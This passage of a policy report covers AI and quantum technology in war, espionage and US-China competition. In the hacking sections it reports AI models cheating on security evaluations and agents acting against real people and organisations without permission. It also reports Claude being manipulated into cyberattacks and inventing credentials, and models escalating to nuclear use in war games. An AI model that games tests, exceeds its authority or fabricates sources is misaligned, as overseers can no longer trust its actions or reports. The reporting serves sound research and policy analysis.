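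These decoders are tiny compared with frontier models. The Shenzhen network's memory layer has 32 units, and the network runs on a programmable chip from the American company AMD that costs far less than a data centre. So a country doesn't need a frontier model or a huge stock of advanced AI chips to build a good decoder for today's machines. Larger codes require more computing power. Senior and colleagues trained their distance-23 decoder on about three billion simulated experiments, and Yang and colleagues estimate that current programmable chips could run their kind of network only up to about distance 13.

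#### What better decoders cannot fix

The best superconducting processors still have an error rate of roughly 0.1% to 1.0% for two-qubit operations, according to *Entangled Frontiers*, Wenting He's 2026 primer for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Useful work in chemistry and materials science will probably require a rate of about 0.0001%, or one error in a million operations. Error correction can provide most of that thousandfold to ten-thousandfold improvement, but only with many more qubits than today's machines have. A decoder that removes a sixth of the errors narrows the gap slightly.

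Some errors also have unknown causes. In a separate test on a 72-qubit chip, Google's researchers saw bursts that affected about 30 neighbouring qubits at once, roughly once an hour. A calculation that takes days would be hit by many of them. Software may help detect such bursts, but engineers will probably have to find the cause and change the hardware.

AI can help with that work too. UNIDIR's primer lists qubit design, device control and algorithm development among AI's uses, and reports promising early experiments in control. Most of these uses still depend on further advances in science and engineering. Other kinds of hardware are also improving. *'A new record in quantum error correction'* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Quantinuum's trapped-ion machine, Helios, achieved a record-low failure rate of 0.0005% in November 2026.

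### What quantum computers could do for AI

Quantum machine learning uses a quantum computer for part of training or running a model. Usually, an ordinary computer converts each piece of data into settings for the quantum computer, which runs a short calculation and returns a measurement. The ordinary computer compares the results with the right answers, changes some of the settings and tries again, much as developers adjust the weights of a neural network.

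Researchers hope that quantum machine learning models could represent some complicated probability distributions more easily than ordinary models can, or match their performance with fewer parameters. For some types of model, they have proved that what the model learns will carry over to new data. According to UNIDIR's primer, the benefits are likely to be greatest on hard, specific problems with fairly small datasets, and quantum machine learning is unlikely to replace ordinary AI.

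Large datasets are a problem because ordinary data has to be loaded into the quantum computer. Forty qubits have 2⁴⁰ amplitudes, about a trillion, and could in principle hold a terabyte of data. But setting a trillion unrelated amplitudes takes about a trillion operations. At a million operations a second, which would be very fast for an error-corrected machine, loading the data once would take nearly 13 days. An ordinary computer can read a terabyte from a fast drive in a few minutes. Measuring the qubits yields only 40 bits and destroys the stored data, so the operator has to load it again for the next run. Engineers have proposed quantum memories that would load data much faster, but these would need about as many components as data items.

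Frontier models are a poor match for quantum computers because developers train them on many terabytes of text, images and code. According to Wenting He, no real-world demonstration has shown a quantum model outperforming the best ordinary AI, which is also improving quickly. Some experiments with hybrid systems have reported benefits for particular tasks, such as detecting intruders in the networks that link drone swarms. But such experiments often compare the hybrid system with an ordinary method of similar size, which is much easier to beat than the best method available.

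Quantum computers could more plausibly help AI by producing training data. A quantum computer that accurately simulated thousands of molecules could provide examples for an ordinary AI model, which would then predict the behaviour of millions more. This approach would not require loading a large dataset into the quantum computer. It could eventually matter for batteries, explosives or armour, but it requires a reliable quantum computer, which engineers have not yet built.

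Using quantum computers for military AI could also make mistaken attacks harder to investigate. With an ordinary AI system, investigators can often replay the data to see how it classified a target. UNIDIR's primer warns that measuring a quantum computer destroys the states that led to its answer, so investigators might be unable to reconstruct them. An army could partly address this by recording the input, settings and result, then running the same calculation thousands of times to see how often it gives that answer. This would show whether the answer was typical, but not why the machine produced it.

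### The limit proved in November 2026

A quantum computer would be much more useful for AI if it could speed up calculations on every kind of data. Aaronson and Ambainis argued in a 2009 paper that such a general speedup could not be exponential for yes-or-no questions, but their argument depended on an unproved conjecture. An AI system proved the conjecture in November 2026.

A research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), running a non-public Anthropic model, produced the proof in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026). According to PSI's paper, random data almost never contains the kind of pattern that most large quantum speedups need. The theorem shows that for a yes-or-no question about random data, a quantum computer can need fewer readings of the data than an ordinary computer, but not exponentially fewer.

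The argument relies on polynomials, which are expressions built by adding and multiplying. If a quantum algorithm reads its input T times, the probability that it answers "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits with a degree of at most 2T. The conjecture held that if the value of such a polynomial varies substantially, at least one bit has a sizeable influence on it. An ordinary computer can therefore find the most influential bit, read it, and repeat this with the remaining bits. Once no influential bit is left, the probability hardly depends on the unread bits, so the computer can give the right answer for most inputs. The number of bits it has to read grows only as a fixed power of T.

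A computer has checked the proof in the language Lean, and *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) explains the proof for other researchers. With this result, AI has helped quantum science in theoretical work as well as in the laboratory.

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, now proved by AI, rules out only a kind of quantum speedup that most specialists already doubted, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*. He was replying to the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who had announced on social media that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. The theorem does not affect Shor's algorithm, which depends on a repeating pattern, or the simulation of molecules. Researchers had also shown in 2022 that exponential speedups are possible on random data when the task is to find something rather than answer a yes-or-no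 question.

The theorem does not rule out quantum machine learning either, because photographs and sentences are far from random. But anyone who claims that a quantum computer will speed up AI has to identify structure in the data that a quantum algorithm can use. Nobody has yet done this for training frontier models.

### Navigation without satellites

Ships, aircraft and missiles rely heavily on satellite signals to navigate, and an enemy can jam or imitate those signals. Most also carry an inertial navigation system, which measures every turn and acceleration and adds them up to estimate position. Small errors add up too, so a good aircraft system typically drifts by about a nautical mile an hour.

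Quantum magnetometers can correct the drift. Rocks in the Earth's crust make the magnetic field slightly stronger in some places than in others. A vehicle can measure these variations along its route and compare them with a map to work out its position. This method would be very hard to jam from a distance because it doesn't rely on a signal from a transmitter.

AI helps by separating the vehicle's own magnetic field from that of the rocks. Engines, wiring and steel parts can produce a much stronger disturbance than the rocks do, and it changes when the pilot turns or switches on equipment. The software learns to estimate this disturbance, subtracts it, and matches the remainder to the map. In 2025 the Australian company Q-CTRL reported flight trials in which its system's position errors were at least 11 times smaller than those of a high-grade inertial system, with a best final error of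 22 metres. The company ran these trials itself, and satellite navigation is still more accurate.

According to UNIDIR's primer, navigation is likely to be among the earliest military uses of AI and quantum technology together, and such systems are beginning to reach the market. They rely on local variations in the Earth's magnetic field and work best at low altitude over well-mapped ground with varied rocks. The variations fade with height, magnetic storms disturb the readings, and much of the ocean floor lacks detailed maps. An armed force would probably use the method as one of several backups.

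Quantum sensors could also help missile submarines avoid detection. These submarines navigate mainly by inertial systems and sometimes have to come near the surface for a satellite fix, which increases the risk of being detected. Sensors that measured gravity or magnetism precisely enough would let them stay deep for longer, which would strengthen second-strike capability.

### Whether submarines can still hide

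The same kinds of sensor might also find submarines. UNIDIR's primer says that quantum magnetometers and gravity sensors could improve the detection of stealthy vessels and vehicles, with AI combining and interpreting the readings. It predicts a continuing contest between better sensors and better countermeasures, and describes most military uses that combine AI with quantum technology as speculative.

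#### Detection ranges

A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Patrol aircraft have carried magnetometers to detect this distortion since the Second World War, but the instruments usually work only within several hundred metres, so crews use them mostly to confirm a position estimated from sonar.

The distortion a submarine causes in the Earth's magnetic field weakens with the cube of the distance, so at twice the distance it is an eighth as strong. A magnetometer a thousand times as sensitive could therefore detect a submarine only ten times as far away, or at about five kilometres if the old range was 500 metres.

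An aircraft with that range, flying at 400 kilometres an hour, could search a strip ten kilometres wide, or 4,000 square kilometres an hour. A hundred such aircraft flying without a break would need about 25 hours to cover ten million square kilometres, roughly the area of Canada. In that time, a submarine moving at only five knots could travel about 230 kilometres and enter an area that the aircraft had already searched. The search would in practice take longer, because the aircraft's height and the submarine's depth use up part of the range.

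At sea, background signals often limit detection more than sensor sensitivity does. Waves, magnetic storms and iron-rich rocks can all produce stronger signals than a distant submarine. Detection is harder still with quantum gravity sensors, because a submerged submarine weighs about the same as the water it displaces and so barely changes the gravity around it.

#### What AI could add

People who expect the oceans to become "transparent" imagine thousands of cheap drones, seabed microphones and satellites collecting clues. AI would combine these clues, each too weak to be useful alone.

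Combining sensors helps more with false alarms than with range. If a hundred magnetometers at similar distances record the same faint signal and their noise is unrelated, averaging their readings makes the signal ten times clearer. Because the signal weakens with the cube of distance, this only about doubles the range. But if a sonar system and a magnetometer each raise a false alarm in 1% of places, and the causes are unrelated, both will do so in only 0.01% of places, leaving searchers a hundredth as many false alarms to check. The benefit is smaller when the same object, such as a shipwreck, sets off both.

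The Cold War gives some support to these worries. From the 1950s, the United States laid microphones on the seabed that could pick up noisy Soviet submarines from hundreds of kilometres away. Analysts identified the submarines by patterns in their sound, a task that AI could now do faster and for many more microphones. The Soviet Union learned much about its vulnerability from John Walker, a spy in the US Navy, and later built far quieter submarines. A navy may therefore be vulnerable for years before it finds out, and fixing the problem may require a new generation of submarines.

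AI could also leave a navy less time to respond. In a thought experiment by Pruet and colleagues, faster research puts undersea sensors decades ahead of expectations while submarines designed for the old conditions are still in service. But the scenario assumes that a lack of research is the main obstacle to better sensors, and the cube law would still limit them even if research improved filtering and lowered their cost.

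#### Countermeasures

Navies can reduce a submarine's magnetism by running currents through coils in the hull, as they already do to protect vessels from magnetic mines. Submarines can also go deeper, or patrol in waters that friendly ships and aircraft defend. An underwater drone can imitate a submarine's sound or magnetic field to draw searchers away. An enemy can also cut, jam or capture the searching side's drones and seabed cables.

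These measures have drawbacks. A navy that keeps its missile submarines in defended waters makes them safer from patrol aircraft, but its rival then knows roughly where to look. Smaller patrol areas also reduce the number of sensors the rival needs.

### Mobile missiles

AI could threaten missile launchers on lorries sooner than it threatens submarines, because satellites can image roads but not deep water. Quantum sensors would add little, since a lorry's magnetic field fades within a short distance. The main advance is software that can examine far more images than people can and follow the patterns of life that Bracken describes.

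The 1991 Gulf War suggests that mobile missiles are hard to find and destroy. Coalition aircraft flew well over a thousand sorties in search of Iraq's mobile Scuds, but a later official survey could not confirm that they had destroyed a single mobile launcher, even though the coalition controlled the air and the desert offered little cover. Sensors have improved greatly since then, but Russia and China have much larger territories and strong air defences.

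Even a highly accurate AI system can produce mostly false alarms when its targets are rare. Suppose a country has 100 launchers among a million lorries of similar size, and the system correctly classifies 99.9% of each. It will find nearly all the launchers, but it will also label about 1,000 ordinary lorries as launchers, so about ten out of every eleven alarms will be false. Analysts can rule out many of these using other clues, such as escorts, radio traffic and the vehicle's starting point.

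The attacker must also keep track of each launcher until a weapon arrives. If satellites pass every 30 minutes and a launcher travels at 60 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within 30 kilometres of its last known position, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. With a pass every five minutes, the area shrinks to about 80 square kilometres, and roads narrow the possibilities further. More satellites would therefore help a great deal, particularly with software that interprets the images immediately. A long-range missile still takes about half an hour to arrive, so the attacker would need to update the missile's target in flight or fire from much closer.

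Launcher crews can respond by hiding in tunnels, moving under cloud or tree cover, and using inflatable decoys. Radar satellites can take images through cloud, but crews can jam them or scatter reflectors that produce false images. Crews can also use AI to plan routes that avoid satellites or to choose movements that look like ordinary traffic.

### What this means for second-strike capability

To succeed, a surprise attack has to destroy almost every weapon the other side could use to retaliate. If a country has eight missile submarines at sea and its rival has an independent 90% chance of finding and destroying each one, the rival will destroy all eight only 43% of the time. One surviving American submarine can carry 20 missiles, each with several warheads, so attacking would be extremely risky even at these odds.

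The calculation is less reassuring if one breakthrough works against every submarine, because the chances of destroying each one would no longer be independent. It is also less reassuring for countries with few submarines. Britain normally keeps one missile submarine at sea and has no other nuclear weapons of its own, so a rival with a 90% chance of destroying that submarine would have a 90% chance of ending Britain's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States also has land-based missiles and bombers, so its planners doubt that a single breakthrough could disarm it.

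The sceptics therefore have the stronger case for the near future, at least for large submarine forces in the open ocean. No public evidence shows that quantum sensors can track submarines over long distances. Mobile missiles are more exposed, mainly because of satellites and AI, but finding some of them is much easier than finding all of them at once.

Governments may still act on the fear that a rival has a secret method of finding their submarines, because they cannot easily rule it out. A worried state may build more warheads or prepare to launch them on warning of an attack. China has built more than 300 missile silos since about 2020, and many analysts think it did so partly to survive a first strike. Launching on warning would be especially dangerous if a sensor or AI system gave a false alarm.

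### What separate governance misses

AI currently helps quantum technology more than quantum technology helps AI. Trained decoders have reduced errors on real quantum chips, and working quantum navigation systems use AI filtering, but quantum computing's contribution to AI is still a forecast. A country with strong AI may therefore build better quantum computers somewhat sooner, but there is less reason to expect a cycle in which a lead in either technology quickly produces a lead in the other.

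Even a one-way connection matters for policy. SIPRI's *Governing the Risks at the Intersection of AI and Quantum Computing* (2026) notes that people increasingly use AI to design, run and maintain quantum computers, yet states still govern the two technologies separately. In their analysis for SIPRI, Blanchard and Krelina argue that separate governance creates problems because some risks arise from combining the technologies. The European Union's draft Quantum Act, for example, mentions that frontier AI could endanger post-quantum cryptography but omits the other risks of using AI to speed up quantum development.

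American export controls on quantum computers set their thresholds by the number of qubits and the error rate of the hardware. A better decoder changes neither number, but it can make the same hardware more useful. A government that judges a rival's progress only by its hardware could also underestimate how soon the rival will have a code-breaking machine (CRQC), and set its own deadlines for new encryption too late.

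According to SIPRI, governments can already protect both technologies through research security, which includes checking research partners and limiting access to sensitive work. These measures are unlikely to stop rivals from matching today's decoders. *Modular Neural Decoder for Surface Code Memory and Logic on Superconducting Processors* (2026) describes a decoder that closely matches AlphaQubit's accuracy on data Google had already made public. Research security could be more effective at protecting unpublished measurements from newer chips, which a rival would need to train a decoder for those machines.

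## What AI has changed in war and intelligence so far

Unlike quantum computing, AI already has a record in war and espionage. People have mostly used it to do familiar work faster. There is much less evidence that AI has given one great power an advantage over another, partly because the best-documented case is a war between the United States and a far weaker country.

### Targeting in the Iran war

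The United States and Israel began a large air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. Within 24 hours they had struck more than 1,000 targets and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they did so with the help of the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir, and that the number of targets struck reached 13,000 within a month.

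Maven combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports and picks out possible targets. It supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to Foreign Policy In Focus' *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). In March the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which gives it long-term status and is meant to secure its funding.

A rate of a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, depends on how many aircraft and missiles are ready as well as on software. On the first day of the 1991 Gulf War, long before Maven, coalition aircraft flew more than 2,000 sorties. Military staffs prepare the opening targets of a war in advance, so AI should help more in later weeks, when commanders need to find new targets quickly.

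Over the rest of the first month, the pace in Iran averaged about 400 targets a day. By July Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of American forces in the region, had reportedly told Washington that the target list "had been mostly exhausted". But in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and the few oil tankers that tried to use the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

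The campaign is good evidence that AI helps a strong air force strike faster, but poor evidence about a war between great powers. Iran could do little to stop American aircraft, and the United States could have bombed many of the same places without Maven, only more slowly. Speed would matter more against China, whose ships and missile launchers move, but China could also jam the networks that carry Maven's data or attack the satellites that supply it. Ukraine's drone software is a clearer example of an advantage over a major power, though a short-lived one.

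### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to O'Connor, though other reports give slightly different numbers. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by late November, so most of what is known about AI's role comes from unnamed officials.

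Officials cited in several news reports blamed the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, writes that Bloomberg, drawing on officials involved in the Pentagon's review, also reported old satellite images and staffing cuts. The headline overstates the reported findings, in which AI is one of several causes. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, traces the error to an intelligence record that nobody had adequately updated after the site changed.

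Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's September report *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*.

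These accounts can all be true, because software can work as designed and still pass on a wrong record. People have made similar mistakes without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because military databases still listed the embassy at its old address.

AI may still have made the mistake more likely by leaving people less time to check. If ten teams had to review 1,000 targets in a day between them, each team would have about 14 minutes per target. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up this kind of error if it merely copies existing procedures. AI could also help prevent such errors, for instance by comparing each target with recent images and flagging any site that has changed, but Lewis said armed forces rarely ask for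 such features.

According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the monitoring group Airwars studied the first American experiments with AI targeting in Somalia and found no sign that AI had reduced civilian harm. Harm increased, but AI was not necessarily the cause, because the United States loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017 and then carried out many more of them.

### How well frontier models can hack

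The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures their hacking ability partly with simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The network is small and weakly defended, and AISI thinks the 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

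Anthropic's lead over its American rivals was brief. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks, Digital Watch reported in *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI published the result on 30 April. On AISI's hardest individual tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Anthropic's Mythos 68.6%, according to Digital Today.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. Earlier ranges contained a weakness for the model to find, but this one had no deliberate way in. AISI tested three OpenAI models on it and published the results on 1 December. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that they had expected the range to hold for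 a lot longer.

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model typically took 15.4 hours to complete the test, at a cost of $168, while GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability.

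The test was easier than an attack on a well-defended ministry would be. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a network setup error gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) notes that the network had automatic protection, but no person or AI system was responding to the attack. The network was also small, had no real users, and used no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. However, the models could have done better with a human guiding them or a bigger budget.

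Results on real products are more mixed. The security company Irregular asks models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its paper *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". A government's best-protected systems are probably closer to that category than to the easy one.

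A government that used such models would also have to control them. AISI has found models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. In one routine test, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. A military hacking operation that spread beyond its target in this way could start an unintended crisis.

### AI in real attacks

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a suspected Chinese state-backed group had manipulated its AI model, Claude, into attacking about 30 targets worldwide. Bloomberg Government's *Why Are Cyberattacks on the Rise?* (2026) reports that the company called it the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out with little human involvement, and said it had succeeded "in a small number of cases". According to ICAEW, a British accountants' body, Anthropic also admitted that Claude had invented usernames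 and passwords and had presented public information as secret.

The campaign is a poor example of a national lead in AI. An American company had built the best tool available, and a Chinese group could apparently use it by misrepresenting its purpose to the model. The United States did benefit in one way from owning the technology, because Anthropic could detect the campaign and close the accounts, which would have been impossible if the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers.

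Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks with AI agents since September 2026, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The American cyber defence agency, CISA, similarly concluded that the new tools change the speed and scale of attacks but not the tactics, according to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT*.

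This partly matches an earlier forecast by the NCSC, which expected most hostile groups to adapt commercial and open-source models. It also expected the most important change by 2027 to come from AI that helps attackers find and exploit new flaws. Mythos and the Astra models can do this in tests, but the attacks the agency described in November mostly did not depend on it. The most skilled attackers are the least likely to be caught, so the public record may understate what intelligence agencies are doing.

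Even familiar attacks can do more damage when they are faster. Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, said that existing rules gave officials 30 days to fix a software flaw, or 15 for a critical one, but that they no longer had that long, according to Defense One's *Advanced AI models bring government to ‘reflection point,’ CIA official says* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's typical time on Zero Energy is less than a twentieth of the 15-day limit. Defenders can use the same models, and *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports that the British government is already testing them on its own networks.

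### Intelligence analysis

Intelligence agencies collect far more information than their staff can read, so they have an obvious use for AI. In April 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that Ellis promised analysts AI "coworkers" that would draft key judgments, edit text and compare drafts with the agency's standards, but would not "do the thinking". Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

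The National Security Agency has similar plans. Its cybersecurity chief said that tasks that now take days or weeks would be done "much faster" (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, 2026). The CIA has reorganised its technology offices around AI and quantum computing, and its director, John Ratcliffe, cited recent operations in Venezuela and the Middle East as examples of technology's impact (SC Media, *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing*, 2026).

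All of these statements come from officials who want money or support for AI, and they describe activity more than results. The number of projects does not show how many were useful. A better measure would be how often analysts using AI reached a correct judgement sooner than analysts without it, but the agencies have not published such a comparison, and secrecy may prevent it.

Rhombus Power, an American contractor, says it used AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months in advance with 80% certainty, according to Fortune (2024). That would have been in October 2021. Around the same time, American intelligence agencies were using satellite images and intercepted communications to warn the White House about Russian preparations, so the forecast may have told the government little it did not know. One correct forecast also cannot show that the 80% was accurate. Testing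 that would require checking whether about four in five of the company's other 80% forecasts came true.

Speed can still be an advantage when information loses value quickly. An analyst who finds a missile unit in ten minutes rather than a day may be able to warn a commander before it moves. Speed helps less with questions about a foreign leader's intentions, where the difficulty is usually a lack of reliable evidence. AI can also add errors. If a model presents an invented source as real, as Claude did with invented passwords, an analyst has to spend some of the time saved on checking.

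The CIA has shortened the delay before its staff can use new models. An official in its AI office said in a webinar that some reach users within seven to ten days of release, MeriTalk reported. That is much shorter than the five-year lag Paul Scharre described for the American military as a whole. The CIA may be able to move faster because mistakes in a draft are easier to correct than those in a strike.

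### Models in simulated nuclear crises

No government is known to let an AI model make decisions about nuclear weapons, but leaders may ask one for advice in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had frontier models play the leaders of rival nuclear states. In 95% of the games, at least one side used nuclear weapons.

The games used seven scenarios. Some had no deadline, while others ended after 12 to 20 turns. They also differed in whether one side had more at stake than the other and whether the players had a reason to attack first.

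On each turn, a model chose one of 30 options on an escalation ladder. The lowest options were concessions, and a score of 0 meant all forces returned to where they had started. Eleven options covered conventional escalation. Announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration scored 125, a limited nuclear strike on a military target scored 450, and an attack on the enemy's capital and population scored 1,000. The 95% therefore includes games in which nuclear use remained limited.

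The design may have encouraged escalation. Ten of the 30 options involved nuclear weapons, which kept them constantly in view. A deadline also gives players less reason for restraint, because one who is losing on the last turn does not have to live with the consequences.

Critics also object that the games do not resemble real command. A president hears from advisers, allies and military officers who may refuse or delay, and knows that real people will die. The models had no such experience and may have treated the crisis as a game or a story. Human players have escalated in simulations too. Proud Prophet, a 1983 American war game, ended in an all-out nuclear exchange, although no president has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. No experienced human players played the same seven scenarios, so it is hard to know how much of the 95% is due to the models and how much to the rules.

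The result is still a reason for caution about AI advice. A leader who asks a model for options in a crisis might receive a well-argued case for a limited nuclear strike, and an adviser under time pressure might not notice what the model left out. Every nuclear power that used such models would face this danger, so it does not favour the country with the best model.

### How long a lead in AI lasts

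In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a new model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model they had tested but well behind the leading American ones.

| Test | Leading American models | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through The Last Ones | 28.5 of 32 steps | 17 of 32 steps |
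| Complete attacks on The Last Ones | 6 and 7 out of 10 attempts | 1 out of 10 attempts |
| Known software flaws turned into full control of the program | 20 of 41 on average | 0 of 41 |

The size of the American lead depends on which of these results matters most. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones about three months after Mythos became the first model to do so, but it was much less reliable. It had not caught up on the hardest results in the other test. A 10% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try many networks and needs to enter only one, but an attack on a particular military network requires much greater reliability.

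Other tests suggest the gap has narrowed. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open models, both Chinese, were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The open models were also cheaper to run. A long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. AISI cautioned that these results did not show whether open models would soon match the large gains that Mythos and GPT-5.5 had made.

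Chinese models may be closer to American ones in general ability than in hacking. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 465* that Kimi K3 usually matched or slightly trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the benchmarks that major developers report, but also notes signs of brittleness. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training on another model's answers, may explain why the gap is wider in hacking. A distilled model would learn least about subjects on which the public version of the original refuses to help, and American developers restrict help with hacking.

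The United States has since moved further ahead in at least one respect, because the Astra models can break into Zero Energy, a network far better defended than The Last Ones. By 1 December AISI had tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, so there was no direct comparison with a Chinese model. Both countries may also have stronger unreleased models.

A lead of four to seven months could be valuable for espionage. An American agency that received a new model within ten days would have several months to find flaws in foreign networks before a comparable open model appeared, and access gained in that time could last for years. But companies in the leading country have to use the same months to repair their own systems. Once an open model catches up, its safeguards offer little protection, because anyone who has the weights can remove them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting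 attacks even before its weights were public. Moonshot later released the weights, TechInformed reported.

American companies are adopting Chinese models. The November 2026 House report on Chinese open-weight models named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The models are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The committee chairmen behind the report consider their use a security risk and want to bar them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

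A company can run a Chinese model on its own computers without sending any data to China, but the model might have hidden flaws, and the chairmen warn that removing such models later would take years. Companies that use Chinese models have evidently decided that, for many commercial purposes, the best American model is not worth the extra cost, so having the most advanced models does not guarantee that even a country's own companies will use them.

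## Whether talk of an arms race helps to cause one

American leaders often describe AI as a race with China that the United States must win. Critics object that this description is wrong, that it pushes both countries to go faster, or that it mainly helps people who want public money or lighter rules. Each objection needs its own evidence, because a company can profit from an accurate warning, and a false warning can still frighten a rival into racing. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) discusses both the risks of race talk and the risks of an actual race, such as less care over safety and a greater chance of conflict.

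### Whether the United States and China are racing

A race needs at least two competitors who want to reach the same goal first. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Chinese policy puts more weight on using AI throughout the economy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research by Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, notes that China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work as well as people. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing also hasn't gathered the country's chips into a single project, which an all-out attempt to build AGI would probably require.

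Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, likewise doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) makes the milder criticism that calling the competition a race treats two different strategies as one.

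China's restraint may partly reflect a shortage of chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would not make sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less money. A government whose laboratories face these limits would behave in much the same way whether it was unwilling or unable to race. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI.

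The evidence for a race to AGI is stronger within the United States than between the United States and China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length an argument that the existing race is mostly between American companies. China and the United States clearly compete over chips, weapons and markets, but that does not show that both are trying to reach superintelligence first.

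### How expectations can start a race

Talk of a race could still start one, because a government's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose two states each decide whether to hold back or race, without knowing the other's decision. The table shows what each outcome is worth to the state making the choice.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 4 | 0 |
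| State races | 3 | 2 |

Both states do best if both hold back, but a state that holds back alone gets the worst result. If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Holding back is better only if p is above 2/3.

Talk matters if it changes a state's estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back. Suppose a state puts that chance at 80%, and then hears the rival's leaders vow to win the race. If leaders who plan to race are three times as likely to make that speech as leaders who plan to hold back, the chance falls to 57%, which is low enough that the state should race. But if both kinds of leader are equally likely to make the speech, perhaps to please voters, the chance stays at 80%.

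The more a state fears losing the race, the surer it must be that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. If holding back while the rival races is worth −4 instead of 0, a state should hold back only if p, the probability that the rival holds back, is above 6/7, or about 86%. A state that was 80% sure its rival would hold back would now race, although nothing about the rival had changed.

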